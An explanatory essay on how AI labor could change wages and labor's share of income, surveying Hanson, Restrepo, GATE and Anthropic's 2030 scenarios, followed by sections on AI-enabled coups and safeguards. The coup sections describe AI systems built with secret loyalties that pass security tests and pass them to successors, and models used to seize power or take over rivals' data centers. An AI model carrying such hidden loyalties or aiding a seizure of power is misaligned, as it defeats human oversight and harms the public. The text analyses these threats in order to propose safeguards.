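
H is human labor, and U is labor by machines intelligent enough to replace people. While such machines cost too much, U is zero and wages rise as the economy grows. Once they are worth buying, investors keep buying them until each machine earns only what it costs to own. A person doing the same work then earns the same amount:

yearly wage = price of the machine × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price falls)

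The falling price counts as a cost because the machine loses value while its owner holds it. Suppose a machine that can do one person's job costs $100,000, the interest rate is 10 percent, and the price halves every two years. The wage is then about $45,000 a year, falling to $22,000 after two years and to less than $3,000 after eight. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to live on if machines need less.

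On assumptions that Hanson considers conservative, economic growth rises from 4.3 percent to 45 percent a year. But the number of minds more than doubles every year, so output per mind keeps falling.

People could still get rich in this economy if they owned part of it. In Hanson's view, which the blog post *What the Future Holds* restates in plain English, machines would earn only their subsistence while people lived well on their property. A person with nothing to sell but labor would need help from someone who owned property.

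Hanson allows one exception. Owners of capital may want some services only from people, perhaps for the status of having a human waiter. If they spend a constant share of output on such services, wages rise with the economy even after machines can do everything else.

The machine price in this argument is the cost of hardware that can do a whole job. That cost can fall while chips get more expensive, just as the cost of a given level of AI performance fell in 2026 even though chip prices rose.

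### Restrepo's compute-equivalent wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a gentler conclusion about pay. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, imagines a world where some finite amount of compute can do every kind of work. For each kind:

work done = human labor + compute used ÷ compute needed to match one unit of human labor

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Producing food and energy, doing science and keeping order are likely examples. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. As compute grows, machines take on every kind of bottleneck work, because leaving any of it entirely to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy.

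After that, output is a simple sum:

output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of human labor) + supplementary work left to people

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker on the task that takes machines the most compute

Here A is the value of what one more unit of compute produces, which is also the price of compute. People who do only supplementary work earn less than the second formula gives, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work too.

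Take a software engineer who debugs programs and designs new ones, with invented figures for the compute and the $3.30 per H100-hour that Anthropic first paid SpaceX:

| Task | Compute to replace one hour of human work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 0.5 H100-hours | $1.65 |
| Designing a program | 20 H100-hours | $66 |

In this model, people are paid for the compute they save, so expensive chips protect their wages. The engineer should design programs all day instead of debugging, for $66 an hour. If a better algorithm cuts the compute needed for design to 5 H100-hours, the wage falls to $16.50. If the price of compute then doubles, the wage rises to $33.

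Real prices already show part of this pattern. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, while an engineer might earn $50 to $100 for it. Engineers kept their pay because GPT-5 couldn't do the rest of their jobs.

Labor's share of income can be no larger than human compute divided by all compute, human and machine. If replacing each of four billion workers takes 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's figure for a brain, labor's share would fall to half or less once the world had two billion H100e, a hundred times the stock at the end of 2025. At 3.3-fold growth a year, that would take about four years. If each worker took 100 times as much compute, it would take eight years, though chip investment is unlikely to keep growing that fast for so long. The calculation also assumes that AI can do all valuable work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025),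 in *Discussion*, stress that Restrepo's predictions are about a world with such AI (AGI) and abundant compute.

Restrepo nevertheless argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. A small part of the workforce could move to a zone without AI, work exactly as people did before, and produce as much as they used to. If these workers were earning less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources efficiently. So they must earn at least their old wages on average. The argument covers workers as a group, and individuals can still lose a great deal.

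This also holds only if compute and labor are the only scarce inputs. If the people in the zone needed land, they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo accepts this, but replies that wages plus the income from land would still rise and that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Workers who own no land would receive none of the land income, however, so they might not benefit from that rise.

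His two possible transitions affect workers very differently. If compute is scarce, employers automate tasks gradually, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, firms automate a task as soon as someone finds out how, and the pay of people who did it can drop suddenly. Both constraints were present to some degree in 2026. Chips were scarce, and agents failed at most whole jobs no matter how much compute they got.

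### When something else is scarce

*GATE* brings in the other inputs that Restrepo leaves out. It treats compute as a way to accumulate labor, much as an economy accumulates buildings:

digital workers on a task = compute assigned to the task ÷ compute needed per worker

The divisor grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task. Digital and human workers add together on tasks that AI can do, and people do the rest. Output then depends on three inputs:

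output = technology × (combined tasks)^(1 − α − μ) × capital^α × fixed resources^μ

Capital includes factories and railways, and fixed resources include land. The tasks complement each other, so a great deal of one can't make up for too little of another. To see how much this matters, suppose the exponent on combined tasks is 0.6, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the other inputs don't change. With an unlimited number of digital workers, output would rise at most this much:

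| Tasks AI can do | If people move to the remaining tasks | If people cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 90 percent | 16 times | 4 times |

Once a country reaches these limits, it gains nothing by buying more chips. It gains if AI learns more tasks, displaced workers retrain, or the country builds more factories. *GATE* has a planner make all decisions for the good of a representative household, so it can't show who would receive the income.

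Even if AI could do every task, a shortage of ordinary capital could limit output and push down wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that physical capital may be much harder to expand than AI hardware, giving the example of doubling the American railroad network. With the same exponent of 0.6 and a fixed amount of capital, a workforce 100 times as large produces 16 times as much, and the wage of each worker, human or digital, falls by 84 percent. Doubling the workforce again adds 52 percent to output and cuts the wage by another quarter.

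This explains much of the disagreement between Hanson and Restrepo. In Restrepo's model, each additional chip adds the same benefit, because compute can produce all the other inputs the chip needs. In Hanson's model, returns diminish and computers keep getting cheaper, so the value of a chip's work falls.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals could lead to stagnation and a collapse in wages. They also expect compute to earn very high returns for a time, possibly a long one, until investors have built enough of it that it earns no more than other capital. If minerals were the fixed resource, an owner of data centers might eventually earn less than an owner of copper mines.

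### Who gets the money by 2030

These models mostly describe a distant economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute, cover the period up to 2030. In their model, AI automates a growing share of office and other cognitive work, and displaced workers have to look for jobs in other occupations. Kshirsagar (2026), in *Does the Current AI Buildout Depend on an Automation Agenda?*, lists the results for the US in 2030:

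| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to GDP | $540 billion | $2.8 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
| Addition to labor income | $121 billion | $282 billion | $101 billion |
| Labor's part of the gain | 22 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Labor's share of all income (60 percent without AI) | 59.4 percent | 56.1 percent | 45.2 percent |

Workers as a group do best in the substantial scenario. In the extreme one, the economy is a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers' total earnings are almost the same as they would be without it. Some workers lose much more than others. White-collar employment falls by about 4 percent in the substantial scenario and by more than 20 percent in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

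The table does not show which owners of capital get the gains. AI companies have to earn back the money they have put into data centers, and they expect the servers to last only five or six years. Kshirsagar, of Princeton, points out that the companies can take a share of new growth or a share of what employers now pay workers, about $16 trillion a year in the US. Revenue of $1 trillion a year, roughly where Li and Bye's trend for the leading developers ends in 2027, would be nearly twice the American gain in the modest scenario, 36 percent of it in the substantial scenario and 9 percent in the extreme one. Some revenue comes from abroad, but in the modest scenario much of the rest would have to come out of wages or other companies' profits, or investors would lose money.

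AI developers may not capture the money their customers save by using AI. A developer with the only model that can debug a program can charge almost as much as an engineer. But if two developers have equally good models, they will undercut each other until the price is near the cost of compute. The employer then keeps the savings until its competitors also buy agents and cut prices. Most of the gain then goes to the people who buy the software, including workers, whose pay buys more.

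Prices in 2026 fit this account fairly well. Customers paid several times what it cost to run Fable 5, which only Anthropic could provide, while anyone could rent hardware and run DeepSeek V4 Pro at cost. A developer's profit therefore depends heavily on staying ahead. A chip owner can profit no matter which developer leads, but only while chips are scarce.

Investment in AI can also lower wages before AI replaces anyone. Krugman, in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate that a 200-megawatt data center costs $8.2 billion and says it will typically employ 50 to 150 people. The same money would support over 10,000 jobs elsewhere, at the American average of $700,000 in fixed assets per worker. He calculates that if data centers absorb more than $10 trillion through 2032, that capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it otherwise would. He expects this to lower wages more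 than it raises unemployment.

That calculation assumes that nearly every dollar spent on data centers would otherwise have gone into ordinary businesses. It also uses the average capital per worker, although the projects that data centers displace could need much more or less. The direction of the effect is therefore more convincing than the figure of ten million.

### Limits on replacing people

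One reason machines might not take on all bottleneck work is that physical tasks may need far more compute than mental ones. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one assumption in Restrepo's model to allow for this difference, based on the observation that logic is easy for computers while walking and handling objects are hard. If essential physical tasks need enough compute, people keep doing them for a long time, and labor keeps a positive share of a growing economy. With a fixed limit on compute, people could keep doing them forever. A country could then have hundreds of millions of AI agents and a shortage of electricians, who would be very well paid.

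Other jobs need a person who can be held responsible for mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that the bottleneck is the cost of human verification. If an agent drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer charges $300 to check it, cutting the agent's price to 20 cents lowers the total by less than 1 percent. The paper predicts that people will remain important for deciding what to do, checking the results and accepting liability. In Restrepo's model, a legally required human signature has the same effect as a task that no amount of compute can do.

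Restrepo is skeptical that the human touch will protect many jobs. He asks whether anyone would refuse a sick child the best medical diagnosis because it came from a machine. His argument is strong where jobs depend on trust, since people can learn to trust a system that works, but weaker where they depend on legal authority, because a court or parliament can reserve a decision for people even if a machine would make it better.

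Organizations can also be slow to use agents they could afford. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's work on the economics of advanced AI, said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. A company has to give agents access to its records, decide who checks their work and reorganize jobs around them. If that takes three years, the size of the country's compute stock will make little difference to its output in the meantime.

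Finally, someone has to buy what the agents make. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that Anthropic's scenarios count only what the economy can produce. If workers lose their incomes and spend less, companies may leave agents idle. In Hanson's model, this cannot happen because people consume or invest everything the economy produces. Owners could make up for lost consumer spending by building more data centers, but only as long as they expected demand for the output.

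### Governments that need fewer people

A ruler needs soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to run the state, and taxpayers to earn the money that pays for both. Each group can refuse, or do the job badly on purpose. Anthropic argues that this dependence on human enforcers has limited authoritarian rule in the past, and that powerful AI may remove the limit.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, work out how this could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe these mechanisms:

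- **Singular loyalty.** A head of state or military commander replaces people with AI systems that obey only that leader. It might be enough to automate a small part of the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project builds systems that pass every security test but secretly serve that person. If AI systems develop their own successors, they could pass the loyalty on.
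- **Exclusive access.** A few people get sole use of AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

A large compute stock matters most when a leader has many people to replace, but even the 35,000 chips that the US let G42 buy could run enough agents to do a lot of paperwork. Replacing many officials with copies of one model also removes a protection. Officials judge orders individually, and some may leak an illegal order or refuse it, whereas the copies will usually all react in much the same way. If developers have trained the model to refuse such orders, that could be a strong protection, but if they haven't, there may be nobody to object.

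Some kinds of repression need little compute. By Epoch AI's figures, one rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6 can read about 450 billion tokens a day, or 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 words) for each of 45 million people. A government that already collects its citizens' messages could have a model read them all without owning a large data center. Limiting a country's chips would therefore do little to prevent this kind of surveillance.

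Replacing soldiers and police is much harder. AI agents can identify a dissident from a file, but an arrest requires people or robots, and robots face the same physical limits in policing as in factory work. Anthropic says that surveillance in Xinjiang is already on a scale that humans alone could not achieve, but people there still make the arrests. For some time, rulers may therefore be able to do without many of their clerks and informers while still depending on soldiers and police.

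*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could change governments' incentives as oil has for some governments, by giving them revenue that doesn't depend on a productive, educated population. Anthropic's scenarios suggest that this would take a while. If a government taxes wages at 25 percent and income from capital at 15 percent, 71 percent of its revenue in 2030 comes from wages without AI. In the extreme scenario the share is still 58 percent, so the government depends less on its workers but still needs them.

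### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to write rules against using their systems for a coup and enforce those rules on their own staff. They also want developers to check models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no one has sole access. They recommend that governments set principles for how officials use advanced AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several unconnected suppliers.

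Using several suppliers is probably the easiest of these measures for outsiders to check. If three companies' models run different parts of an army, someone who plants a secret loyalty in one model controls only the part that model runs. But having several suppliers doesn't protect against a president who can legally tell all three companies whom their systems must obey. The principles for government use address that danger, for example by requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, but they may need the president's approval.

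The report recommends acting early. While no one knows who would benefit from a coup, even powerful leaders have good reason to guard against one by somebody else. They no longer have that reason once they have a loyal AI workforce.

### Data centers as points of control

An AI workforce is in some ways easier for a state to control than a human one. At the rates used earlier for a one-gigawatt site, Krugman's 200-megawatt data center could run about 4.6 million DeepSeek agents with at most 150 human employees. A government can send inspectors or troops to that one site. The data center can't move, shows up on satellite images, and stops running when someone cuts the power.

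A government can also tax the data centers in its territory. Restrepo suggests that the public could treat compute like land and share the income from it. So far that income is too small to replace taxes on wages. At $3.30 per H100e-hour, the roughly 14 million H100e that five American companies owned at the end of 2025 would rent for about $400 billion a year. A 10 percent tax would bring in $40 billion, about a tenth of 1 percent of American GDP. If a government taxes compute much more heavily than its neighbors do, companies may build their next data centers in those neighboring places instead.

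A government that seizes a data center doesn't automatically get AI workers, because the developer of a closed model may refuse to cooperate. The government could run an open-weight model instead, which might be enough for routine administration.

All this protects the public from companies better than from the state. If the danger is a ruler who no longer needs people, having only a few data centers, which the ruler can seize, makes it worse. Checks on the ruler then have to come from abroad or from inside the government, such as from courts that can stop a seizure.

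Other countries can limit a government's AI workforce by withholding chips, but this works slowly. Advanced chips depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the US, so very few governments could replace a large AI workforce without other countries' consent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* describes an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the US. But chips already installed keep working after shipments stop. If they last the five or six years that cloud companies assume, a ruler could use them through a whole term of office.

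### Rivals, and the possibility of a decisive lead

When compute is split among several holders, they may keep one another in check. At the end of 2025, no developer used more than about 15 percent of the world's compute, so any one company trying to seize power would have faced others with AI agents of their own. Rivals can search for flaws in each other's models, defend networks that one of them attacks and tell the public what they find.

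This protection is weaker than the number of companies suggests, because the largest are all American, so a single government has authority over them. They also rent chips from each other. A company's share of compute can change quickly, particularly if AI starts to speed up AI research.

A large enough lead in model quality could also outweigh a rival's larger number of agents. If one group had a model that could break into any computer system, a thousand copies might be enough to shut down millions of weaker agents or take over the data centers where they run. Anthropic expects a government that gets a new military capability from AI to use it within weeks, which leaves rivals little time to catch up. This is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat exclusive access as a danger in itself, regardless of the group's share of the world's chips.

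No one has shown that AI can create a lead of that kind. Defenders can use strong models too, and they can disconnect important systems or keep people in charge of them. Even after a successful attack, the new rulers would have to collect taxes, run hospitals and keep order across the country. A few thousand brilliant copies couldn't do that, so the rulers would need a very large number of ordinary agents or the cooperation of the people they had overthrown.
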